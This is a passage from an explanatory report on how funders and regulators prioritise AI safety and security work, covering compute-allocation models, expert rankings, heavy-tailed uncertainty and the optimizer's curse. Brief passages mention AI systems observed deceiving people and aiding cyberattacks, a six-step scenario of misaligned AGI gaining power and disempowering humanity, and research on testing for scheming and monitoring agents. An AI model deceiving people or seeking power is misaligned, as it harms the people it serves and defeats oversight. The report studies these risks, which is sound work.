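| Constant | 57.68% | 57.68% | 54.83% |
| Two stages | 52.14% | 52.14% | 51.06% |
| Twelve stages | 51.01% | 51.01% | 50.10% |

If the regulator takes all the extra compute from customers and then learns that customers can't use what the company frees at the end, it has chosen the wrong source. With a twelve-stage plan, though, it loses only 0.91 percentage points of risk reduction, less than 4% of what it could have achieved. Timing matters much more. Moving customer-funded safety work towards the start of the period, instead of keeping it constant, cuts the risk by 6.67 points, because early knowledge reduces all later danger.

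The table doesn't measure the opposite mistake of slowing research when customers could have used the freed compute. Near the customer-funded plan, customers then lose almost 80% more services for each unit of compute moved from research than they would if they couldn't use the freed compute. A plan that assumes they can't use it could therefore break the limit on lost services.

### When the wrong source costs more

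The small loss depends on the baseline inputs. The table below compares the best twelve-stage plan that can cut research with the best one that takes compute only from customers. It assumes that customers can't use any of the freed compute.

| Change to the baseline | Extra risk from taking compute only from customers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 points |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, not 75% | 0.33 points |
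| Customers may lose 34.5% of services, not 11.5% | 7.78 points |
| Customers may lose 69.1% of services | 15.53 points |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute, not 50% | 8.5 points |
| The value of extra services falls off faster | 13.1 points |

The chance of catastrophe behaves like a shared input here. Changing it scales the hazard under every plan by the same factor, so the switching value stays at 63.5%, but the loss from a mistake changes.

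The limit on lost services matters because each further unit taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Once the limit exceeds about 30%, taking additional safety compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers can use everything the company frees. At a limit of 69.1%, refusing to cut research then adds 8.92 points of risk.

The research share may be the most important of these changes, since the baseline assumes 50% and the recommendation changes at about 64%. Above that share, capability research is the better source however much compute customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability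 research could still be below 64%. If it is above 64%, the loss of 0.91 points is wrong for Anthropic, and 8.5 is probably closer.

### Fixing a rule before knowing how safety research works

Gan also tested constant rules that the regulator must choose before it knows how safety research works. The test covered 13 possibilities, including safety research that is a quarter as productive as expected, knowledge that loses value as AI advances, and danger that continues after the period ends. For each one, Gan compared the chosen rule with the best constant rule for a regulator who knew that possibility was true.

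In the ten cases where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the chosen rule was at most 0.15 points worse than the rule an informed regulator would choose at the baseline limit on lost services. In the other cases, each unit of safety compute speeds up AI as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research does. The gap there rose to as much as 5.90 points if customers could use all the freed compute, and 4.86 if they could use none. Customers lose less service to safety work when it brings better AI sooner, so an informed regulator could require more of it without exceeding the limit.

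In this test, learning whether safety work advances capability would cut the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would leave it unchanged. Weak safety research greatly raises the risk but hardly changes which constant rule is best.

The ten small regrets come from comparing constant rules only with each other, so they leave out the 6.67 points that better timing could save. A rule with a small regret can also be unsafe. If the danger continues at full strength after the period ends, the chosen rule leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, and no constant rule does better.

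### An AI security agenda with two rankings

Funders without such a model often ask experts to rate research areas. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) presents two rankings based on the views of more than 20 experts. AI security includes protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, and protecting other computers from attacks by AI.

The researchers began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects, which grew to 68. At a workshop, 14 experts rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts rated the effort it would take, and the researchers searched public sources for existing work on the same problem. They then calculated

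cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Effort includes organizational difficulty as well as money. The last term assumes that a new project would share the credit equally with every existing one. Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers converted scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the experts.

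By the published scores, only one project, on methods for auditing the security of AI companies, is in the top ten of both rankings.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 (1st) | 0.18 |
| Permission systems for AI agents | 46.00 (3rd) | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 (4th) | 0.02 |
| Security audits of AI companies | 36.83 (8th) | 1.74 (2nd) |
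| Standards for expert attack tests | 18.00 | 1.27 (3rd) |
| Hub for security guides and tools | 8.75 | 2.29 (1st) |

Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data and AI models while they are in use. Irregular, a security company, co-led the project. Its summary, *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, explains that the most important projects tend to need government action or deep technical research, while the most cost-effective ones provide basic tools that the field lacks.

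The experts rated the deterrence strategy more than five times as important as the hub, but the hub scores almost 13 times as high on cost-effectiveness. Effort and existing work, the two terms in the denominator, must therefore together account for a factor of nearly 70, so errors in them matter. Errors in the count of existing work matter most for neglected projects. If the researchers missed one existing effort, the correct score is half the published one when they had found none, but only 9% lower when they had found nine. Halving the hub's score would move it from first to third.

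Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their search couldn't cover confidential work by companies and governments. They also disclose that Irregular sells security tests and audits, which rank second and third for cost-effectiveness. The experts supplied the ratings, but Irregular's staff helped design the method. Independent reviewers checked the work for bias.

### Whether close ranks mean anything

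Gekker and colleagues reported how much the raters disagreed about importance. On the original scale of 1 to 5, the standard deviations ranged from 0.50 to 1.34, with an average of 0.89. The ranking tables in the appendix show them as shades of red, and another table gives the numbers. The effort ratings have no such measure, so the cost-effectiveness ranking has no full estimate of its uncertainty.

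The published averages and standard deviations are detailed enough to reconstruct some of the individual ratings. Nine experts must have rated the deterrence strategy, with four giving it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. If one of the 5s had been a 4, the strategy's score would have fallen from 46.89 to 36.89 and its rank from first to seventh.

Converting the ratings also helped put the deterrence strategy first. On the original scale, it averaged 4.00, while permission systems for AI agents averaged 4.25, with five 5s, five 4s and two 3s. The converted scale reverses that order because it makes a 5 worth ten times as much as a 4. That may be right if the best projects are ten times as important as good ones, but it makes the ranking depend mostly on who gives a 5.

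With so few ratings, the deterrence strategy's average has a standard error of about 17 points, while the ten highest scores span only 12 points. Many of the same experts rated several projects, so a generous rater raises several scores at once, and part of that error cancels when the projects are compared. The order within the top ten for importance still carries little information. The lower half of the cost-effectiveness ranking is also fragile. Incident reporting is seventh with 0.59, but changing one of its 14 importance ratings from a 5 to a 4 would lower its score to about 0.47, roughly level with the eleventh-placed project.

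O'Brien and colleagues surveyed a wider field in late 2024 and early 2025. They listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers, of whom 53 took part. Participants rated only the areas they knew, which left an average of about five ratings per area. For each area, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements, that solving its problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm and that $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a "promise" score out of 25.

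| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as AI models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing AI for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing AI for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
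| Testing AI's hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

If one of the three people who rated the importance of weapons tests had scored them a point lower, the area's promise score would have fallen to 18.8, the lowest in the table. The same change to the top-ranked area's rating would have moved it to third. O'Brien and colleagues advise reading the results as directional.

Errors cancel less in this survey than in the security workshop, because different people rated different areas. If the few experts on one subject rate it generously, only that subject's ratings rise. Many participants had also written important papers in the areas they rated, and they may have overrated their own work.

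The promise score is also limited as an estimate of value per dollar because the highest possible score is only 25 times the lowest, while the field-building programmes that the Center for AI Safety evaluated differed by a factor of more than 6,000. Strong agreement that an area matters doesn't measure how much it matters, so a promise score of 20 doesn't mean twice the value of a score of 10.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, part of the survey of 24 risks described earlier, rates risks rather than research areas. It also covers how tractable the most severe harms are, and the experts judged that practical, cost-effective measures by organizations and governments would make AI harms less severe. But a funder can't tell from risk ratings which research area would reduce the risks most per dollar.

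Large gaps between areas are more credible, especially when separate groups of experts find the same gap. Participants in O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated confidential computing as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked it fourth for importance, but its cost-effectiveness score was about a hundredth of the hub's. A funder with much more money could reasonably reach a different conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that programmes for this kind of security engineering cost more than $10 million and last two to five years.

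## How heavy tails make an average depend on one parameter

A funder who is unsure about a project's inputs has to average over all the values its score might take. If those values span several orders of magnitude, a few unlikely high ones can account for most of the average. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, and its average can depend more on a judgement about how far the tail extends than on the best guess at the median.

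Suppose a project is equally likely to achieve 1 or 100 units per dollar. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10, but the average is 50.5. The average is higher because a result ten times better than the midpoint adds 90 units, while one ten times worse subtracts only 9.

### Why the mean can lie far above the median

Multiplying many uncertain inputs tends to produce a lognormal distribution, because their logarithms add up and, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities is roughly normal if no single one dominates it. Earlier, the lognormal described a model's errors around a true score. Here it describes what a funder believes about the true score. If the median is m and the log standard deviation is s, the mean is

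m × exp(s²/2)

| s | Typical factor above or below the median | Mean ÷ median | Chance of exceeding the mean | Share of the mean from the top 1% of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 31% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 16% | 37% |
| 3 | 20 | 90 | 7% | 75% |

Raising s from 2 to 3 multiplies the mean by 12 without moving the median. To choose between them, an analyst has to judge whether the true score has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 27 of the median or within a factor of 139. Few people can judge that well for a research project, so two analysts with the same median can easily disagree tenfold about expected value.

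The spread can also change the order of projects. Suppose the scores in the three-project example are medians, so A's is 4 in a million and C's is 1 in a million. If s is 1 for A and 2 for C, their means are 6.6 and 7.4 in a million. C then ranks first, although its true score has only a 27% chance of exceeding A's. The switching value of s for C is about 1.94, only 3% below the estimate of 2.

If A and C had the same s, both means would rise by the same factor and A would stay four times ahead. Uncertainty about the chance of catastrophe (P) also changes both means by the same factor, as long as it is independent of the other inputs.

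### Multiplying medians, means and ranges

Suppose four independent inputs each have a median of 1 and an s of 1.5, so each is typically off by a factor of 4.5. The variances of their logarithms add, so their product has an s of 3.

Multiplying the four medians gives 1, which is the median of the product but only a ninetieth of its mean. A modeller who enters medians as "best guesses" will therefore greatly understate expected value. Multiplying the four means, about 3.1 each, gives the correct mean of 90.

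Multiplying the ends of the inputs' ranges overstates the uncertainty in their product. Each of the four inputs has a 90% chance of lying between 1/12 and 12. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range from about 1/19,000 to 19,000. The product's actual 90% range is 1/139 to 139, because independent inputs are rarely all extreme in the same direction.

If the inputs are correlated, multiplying their means no longer works either. For two inputs X and Y,

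E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if the inputs tend to rise and fall together. In the example with four inputs, a correlation of 0.2 between the logarithms of every pair raises the mean of the product from 90 to about 1,340. A correlation of −0.2 lowers it to about 6. The median stays at 1 in both cases, so a modeller who checks only the central estimate won't notice the difference.

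Dividing by an uncertain cost can also make average cost-effectiveness look too high. Suppose a project averts 100 deaths and is equally likely to cost $5 million or $20 million. It averts either 20 or 5 deaths per $1 million, an average of 12.5. But a funder who backs many such projects pays an average of $12.5 million for each and averts only 8 deaths per $1 million.

### Power laws and infinite means

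A power law, or Pareto distribution, can have an even heavier tail than a lognormal. The chance that the value exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is now the smallest possible value and a is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. The mean is m × a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite if a is 1 or less.

| Tail index a | Median ÷ minimum | Mean ÷ minimum | Share of the mean from the top 1% of values |
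|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 66% |
| 1.01 | 2.0 | 101 | 96% |

The last two distributions have almost the same median, but their means differ ninefold. Telling them apart takes a lot of data. With 100 observations and an estimated index of 1.1, the standard error is about 0.11, so the index could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.88 to 1.32. The mean is about four times the minimum value if the index is 1.32, and infinite if it is 0.88.

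Some authors quote the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1, instead of the tail index a. A reader who mistakes a density exponent of 2.1 for the tail index will calculate a mean of 1.9 times the minimum instead of the correct 11 times.

### Why simulated averages are unstable

Monte Carlo simulation can miss the part of the distribution that contributes most to the mean. For a lognormal with an s of 3, the top 1% supplies 75% of the mean. A run of 100 draws has a 37% chance of containing none from that top 1%, and runs without any average about a quarter of the true mean.

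Adding draws reduces the error slowly. The standard deviation of this distribution is 90 times its mean, so an average of 10,000 draws still has a standard error of 90% of the mean. Reducing that to 10% takes about 810,000 draws. Modellers usually estimate the standard error from the draws themselves. If a run misses the extreme values, this estimate is too small, and the average can seem precise when it is far too low.

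For a lognormal, the formula gives the mean without simulation. In more complicated models, an analyst can draw more values from the tail and give each one less weight. Neither method corrects a wrong s. If s should be 2 and the modeller uses 3, a billion draws will give a very precise mean that is 12 times too high. If a power law has a tail index of 1 or less, the simulated average never settles, because the distribution has no finite mean.

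### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument that a tail can determine an expected value concerns climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) used 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate at the time was 3°C, but he inferred a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for greenhouse gases that warming might release from thawing soils, he roughly estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over the next two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

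Weitzman's theorem concerns how much people should give up today to have one extra unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people. In a standard economic model, if consumption falls to a fraction c of today's level, an extra unit is worth c^(−η) times as much as it is today, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much.

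If the logarithm of future consumption is normal with a known standard deviation s, the expected worth of an extra unit is finite. It includes the factor exp(η²s²/2), which comes from the formula for the mean of a lognormal. But we have to estimate s from limited data. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution, whose tails follow a power law. As consumption approaches zero, the worth of an extra unit then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected worth is infinite. More data makes the tails thinner, but the expected worth remains infinite for any finite amount of data.

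Weitzman made the average finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which society would not survive, and so avoided concluding that people should give up everything to prevent climate change. He tied this minimum to a number like the value of a statistical life, which measures how much consumption people would give up for a small cut in their risk of death. His number measures how much consumption a society would give up for a small cut in the risk of its own destruction.

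If that number is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, which is roughly what studies of individuals suggest, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption at that floor is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today, so a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the floor adds about 0.01 to the expected worth of a future unit. If the number is 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 0.1% of today's consumption, an extra unit there is worth about a million times as much as one today, and the same one-in-a-million chance adds about 1.

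Removing the infinity leaves a finite answer that can depend heavily on a number nobody knows well. Weitzman argued that a credible simulation would have to include losses of 99% of consumption or more, which no climate model of the time did. He thought the only real way to avoid this problem was to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

### Nordhaus's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of distribution matters but judged that the theorem's conditions are too limited to cover many uncertain situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he distinguished weak from strong tail dominance. A regulator deciding how far from a fault line people must build could plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 years, then in 10,000. As the regulator considers rarer earthquakes, the best distance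 changes noticeably but eventually settles under weak tail dominance, whereas under strong tail dominance it keeps growing and no best distance exists.

The dismal theorem describes the strong kind, which requires both a very heavy tail and an unlimited value of consumption near zero. Nordhaus thought the second condition unrealistic because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even one in 10 to the power of a million.

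In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck also rejects placing an unlimited value on an extra unit of consumption. With a limit on that value, the expected value is finite even if the distribution of outcomes has a heavy tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one, depending on the limit, the damage from warming and people's aversion to risk. Comparing their tails is therefore not enough to decide which distribution calls for more caution.

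Nordhaus also suggested cutting off the distribution of warming at about 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, based on 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide records from Antarctic ice. He criticized Weitzman for averaging the 95th percentiles of different studies, which is correct only if the studies all use the same data. Independent studies provide more information together than any one does alone, so combining them properly should narrow the range.

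Nordhaus measured the tail of economic disasters using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He estimated a Pareto parameter of 4.22 for ten-year declines of at least 15%, and 2.36 (with a standard error of 0.75) for declines of more than 70%. He concluded that a parameter of 3 would produce an infinite expected value only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

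That threshold seems to mix up two exponents. Nordhaus's condition uses the exponent of the density of consumption near zero, which is one less than the tail index. But he estimates it from the slope of a cumulative distribution, which gives the tail index itself. With a tail index of 3, the expected value becomes infinite at a risk aversion of 3, not 4. His estimates still give a finite answer at Weitzman's risk aversion of 2, but for the largest disasters the estimated tail index exceeds 2 by less than its standard error. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, and a national collapse may be a poor guide to a global one, in which no outside country could send aid.

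Nordhaus concluded that "no loaded gun of strong tail dominance has been uncovered to date". His objections show that the expected value need not be infinite, but the finite value may still be sensitive to the limits he proposes. Weitzman's narrower warning still applies wherever those limits are high and uncertain.

For a funder comparing projects, Nordhaus's more important point is that a heavy tail in outcomes affects a decision only if the decision changes the tail. If no available project could stop the very worst asteroids, their damage is the same whichever project the funder chooses, so it cancels out of the comparison. A modeller therefore needs the distribution of the difference a project makes, which may have a much thinner tail than the distribution of total harm.

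### Replacing point estimates of AI risk with distributions

*Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a 2022 contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, used probability distributions to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Bates borrowed the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who had studied why humanity sees no alien civilizations. They asked how likely it was that there are none to see, which can't be worked out from the average number of civilizations. If a coin toss decided between 10 billion civilizations and none, the average would be 5 billion, but finding none would be unsurprising.

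Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The survey divided a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI into six steps. Respondents assumed that someone had invented AGI and estimated the probability of each step given the ones before it.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
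| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI encounters inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. Bates then drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, but about one in 20 were 50% or higher. A single low answer makes the whole product low, because no other answer can exceed 100%.

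The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by converting each probability to odds, averaging their logarithms and converting the result back. The next table compares it with other summaries of the same survey. The last column applies each figure to the three-project example with its bar of $1,000 per death averted, assuming for illustration that the catastrophe would kill 800 million people.

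| Calculation | Chance of catastrophe | Projects that clear the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the six average answers | 18.7% | A, B and C |
| Mixed answers, ordinary mean | 9.65% | A and B |
| Mixed answers, median | Just under 3% | None |
| Mixed answers, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | None |
| Each person's answers kept together, ordinary mean | 17.3% | A, B and C |
| Each person's answers kept together, geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | None |

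The order of the projects never changes, but the choice of average decides whether the funder should support three of them, two or none.

An expected-value model needs the ordinary mean. If the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the overall chance is 25%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. A funder using 9% would turn down projects that are worthwhile on average. Geometric averaging is easier to justify for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, and Bates leaned towards it for that reason. The funder still has to take an ordinary mean over any remaining uncertainty.

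The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore doesn't show that allowing for uncertainty lowers the expected risk. The six average answers were geometric means of odds, which give extra weight to answers very close to 100%. Multiplying the ordinary means of the six steps instead gives 9.74%, almost exactly the simulation's 9.65%. The mean of a product of independent inputs equals the product of their means, so the simulation wasn't needed to find the mean.

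### Correlated answers and alternative routes

Mixing different people's answers assumes that the steps are independent, which is a more serious problem. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If an analyst mixes their answers, the mean falls to 2.6%, because most of the mixtures combine one person's optimism about some steps with the other's pessimism about the rest.

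In the real survey, mixing the answers cut the ordinary mean from 17.3% to 9.65%, although missing answers may explain part of the gap. Bates acknowledged this weakness but thought the correlations were too small to overturn the main finding that low-risk results are common. The headline figure also depended on a few extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each step raised the figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

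The model's structure also lowers the result. It treats catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen. If any of several routes could lead to catastrophe, a single high estimate can make the total high, and the same method would produce many high-risk results. Bates tested a shorter chain of four steps, which hardly changed the geometric mean, but that version also requires every step to happen.

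The spread of results does matter for the value of information. In the three-project example, a funder who believed the mixed distribution would choose A, because the mean is well above A's switching value of about 3.1%. But about half of the distribution lies below that value, where the outside option is better. Learning P before choosing would let the funder avert up to about 5,000 more deaths in expectation for each $10 million spent. Bates similarly recommended more research into whether the risk is high or low, especially whether people could contain an AI system trying to take power.

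### Probabilities have a limit, but stakes may not

A probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far its mean can be above its median. Suppose P has a lognormal distribution with a median of 5%. With an s of 3, the formula gives an impossible mean of 450%. If the modeller replaces every value above 100% with 100%, the mean falls to 26%. Raising s from 2 to 3 then increases the mean by less than half, from 18% to 26%, whereas it multiplies the mean of an uncapped lognormal by 12.

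The cap limits the mean less when the probability is small. A chance of success with a median of 0.1% can rise a thousandfold before reaching the cap. With an s of 3, its mean is about 3.3%, or 33 times the median. The chance of success is usually specific to one project, so the spread a modeller chooses for it can change the ranking.

The value at stake has no similar limit. If a funder counts only people alive today, the loss is at most about 8 billion lives, ten times the number in the example. If it also counts future generations, the loss has no agreed maximum, and the mean may depend mostly on where the modeller cuts off the tail.

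## What happens when the highest of many noisy estimates is chosen

When a funder picks the project with the highest score, errors no longer average out, even if each estimate was as likely to be too low as too high. A project can come first because it is good, because someone overestimated it, or, often, for both reasons. The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be an overestimate, even if each estimate is right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis.

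Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of 0. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the highest therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The gap grows with the number of options, from 0.56 for two to 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With 30 options it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

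A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows that the errors don't have to be normal or independent. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error (the estimate minus the true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. If estimates are right on average, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

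An overestimate can occur without regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option. In the example, the funder gets 0.85 less than expected but loses nothing by the choice, because the other two options are no better. The next table separates the three true values by equal gaps and keeps the errors at 1. Its overestimates come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), which changed the figure for a gap of 1 from 0.22 in their original simulation to 0.54. The regret figures follow from the same assumptions.

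| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best | Average overestimate of the pick | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The overestimate is largest when the projects' true values are closest together, which is when the choice between them matters least. Regret is largest when the gaps between true values are intermediate, as in the earlier comparison of two projects.

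### Shared errors and the funding bar

Choosing the highest estimate leads to less overestimation when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by 1. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the chosen estimate is too high by 0.5 on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so its average error is zero. If they always err in opposite directions, the chosen estimate is always too high by 1.

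Suppose three equally good AI safety projects have scores with independent errors of a factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 7. A winner that seems to avert a death for $310, as project A does, would actually cost about $2,200 per death. It would miss the $1,000 funding bar despite being as good as the other two. If the errors of equally good options have a correlation of r, the average overestimate on the logarithmic scale is multiplied by √(1 − r).

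If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, selection inflates the winner's score by a factor of only about 1.9, and the true cost would be about $580 per death. The shared error could still be large, but selection doesn't push it upwards. An AI safety project can therefore rank first because its chance of success was overestimated, but not because the chance of catastrophe was misestimated.

### Thirty charities in a simulation

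In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator that estimates how many lives each of 30 options saves per $1 million and picks the option with the highest estimate. The true values average 0, with a standard deviation of 100 lives, so about half of the options do harm. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 lives. Over 10,000 runs, the evaluator typically overestimated its pick by about 50 lives, or 25%. It picked the truly best option slightly more than half the time.

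A follow-up by the same blogger varied the settings. The pick typically saves 181 lives per $1 million with errors of 50, but only 85 with errors of 200. For normal distributions, the average winning estimate rises from about 230 to about 460 over the same range, so the top choice looks better when the evaluator knows less.

The fall from 181 to 85 also implies a value for better information. If research could cut the errors from 200 to 50, an evaluator with $100 million to give away should pay up to $53 million for it, because the remaining $47 million would then save as many lives as the full $100 million would without the research. That is nearly $1.8 million of research for each of the 30 options. The figure depends on whether research can cut errors by three-quarters, which may be impossible for a project whose success nobody can measure.

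Lowering every estimate by the same amount is no substitute for better research, because it can't change which option ranks first. With errors of 200, the blogger had to subtract about 350 lives from every estimate before the winning estimate was right on average. That correction could stop a funder from overpaying when it compares the winner with a funding bar, but the chosen option still saves only 85 lives.

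Heavy-tailed true values reduced the overestimate, because the best option was often too far ahead for errors to put another option above it. Heavy-tailed errors would do the opposite. Correlated errors also reduced the overestimate and led to better choices. When the blogger made the true values similar to each other, ranking became nearly useless.

### When some estimates are noisier than others

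If all the estimates are equally noisy, the highest one is still the best pick, even if it is inflated. The ranking becomes misleading when some estimates are much noisier than others. In another simulation by titotal, 15 "grounded" options had errors of 50 and 15 "speculative" ones had errors of 200, with the same distribution of true values in both groups. A speculative option had the highest estimate 93% of the time, usually because of a large error in its favour. A funder who chose the highest estimate among only the grounded options saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

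When a funder can't tell which estimates are noisy, a very high estimate is itself a sign of noise. Suppose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for half of the estimates and 3 for the other half.

| Estimate | Chance that it is one of the reliable ones | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.53 |
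| 4 | 1% | 0.43 |
| 6 | Almost zero | 0.60 |

An option with an estimate of 4 is worth less on average than one with an estimate of 1, because the estimate of 4 almost certainly came from an unreliable method. A reliable method hardly ever produces a 4.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu described a similar reversal among people and companies in 2012. In their model, as *A normative theory of luck* summarizes it, the greatest successes tend to occur where early success strongly contributes to later success. Early luck can outweigh merit there, so the most successful may have less merit than those just below them. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens found in *When More Selection is Worse* that when each competitor's performance is skill plus noise, repeated selection can first raise and eventually lower the average skill of the survivors.

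These reversals occur only if some estimates are much more reliable than others. That is plausible when a list ranks a training course that has a participant survey against a research agenda that has no comparable record, but less plausible when the same analyst scored three prizes in the same spreadsheet.

### Spreading money over the top few

A funder worried about the curse might divide its money among the options with the highest few estimates. In the blogger's simulations, this reduced the overestimate but usually saved fewer lives, because the second and third choices are also overestimated and are worse on average than the first. With 30 equally noisy options and normal distributions, an even split among the top three achieves about 18% less than funding the top choice alone, whether the errors are 50 or 200.

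Splitting the budget helped when one option's estimate was ten times as noisy as the rest and the evaluator didn't know it. That option often ranked first by luck, but a small portfolio still gave most of the money to more reliable options. When noise varied gradually from option to option, splitting again saved fewer lives. Diminishing returns are a separate reason to split a large budget.

### A ranking of 100 existential threats

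In June 2026 the same blogger applied the curse to existential threats, those that could wipe out humanity. The model has four assumptions:

- An evaluator estimates the probability of 100 threats and looks at the highest.
- The true probabilities follow a power law that starts at one in 10 million, with a tail index of 1, so a tenth of them exceed one in a million and a hundredth exceed one in 100,000.
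- The errors are independent and lognormal, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude.
- Any estimate above 100% becomes 100%.

In the median run, the evaluator overestimated its top threat by a factor of about 60,000. The threat appeared to have roughly a 1% chance of ending humanity, but its true chance was around one in a million. With ten threats instead of 100, the factor was about 1,000. Each extra order of magnitude of error raised the factor roughly a hundredfold.

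Critics replied that the true risks span too narrow a range. Almost all lie between one in 10 million and one in 100,000, while the estimates span about ten orders of magnitude. The blogger then widened the range of true risks and cut the errors to 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold. Assuming that the logarithms are normally distributed gives a rough idea of how much these spreads matter. If true risks and errors both have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the top estimate is about 3,500 times too high, but reducing the errors' standard deviation to one order of magnitude lowers this to about 13 times.

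The model also nearly rules out large risks by assumption, because its power law gives only about a one in a thousand chance that any of the 100 threats truly exceeds 1%. The blogger chose the starting point of one in 10 million so that the winning estimates would be a few per cent, similar to published ones. A higher starting point would raise both the true and the estimated probabilities. The simulation therefore can't show that the true probability behind a published estimate of 5% is one in a million.

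Another objection is that people revise real estimates in response to evidence. Several people identified AI as a danger before anyone ranked it against other threats, and researchers have since observed AI systems deceiving people and helping with cyberattacks. The blogger replies that people who worry about AI influence each other, so their agreement may reflect a shared mistake. In the 2022 forecasting contest described earlier, few participants changed their minds after debating each other, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The objection and the reply are both fair, but the model has no term for evidence, so we can't use it to determine how much of the original error remains.

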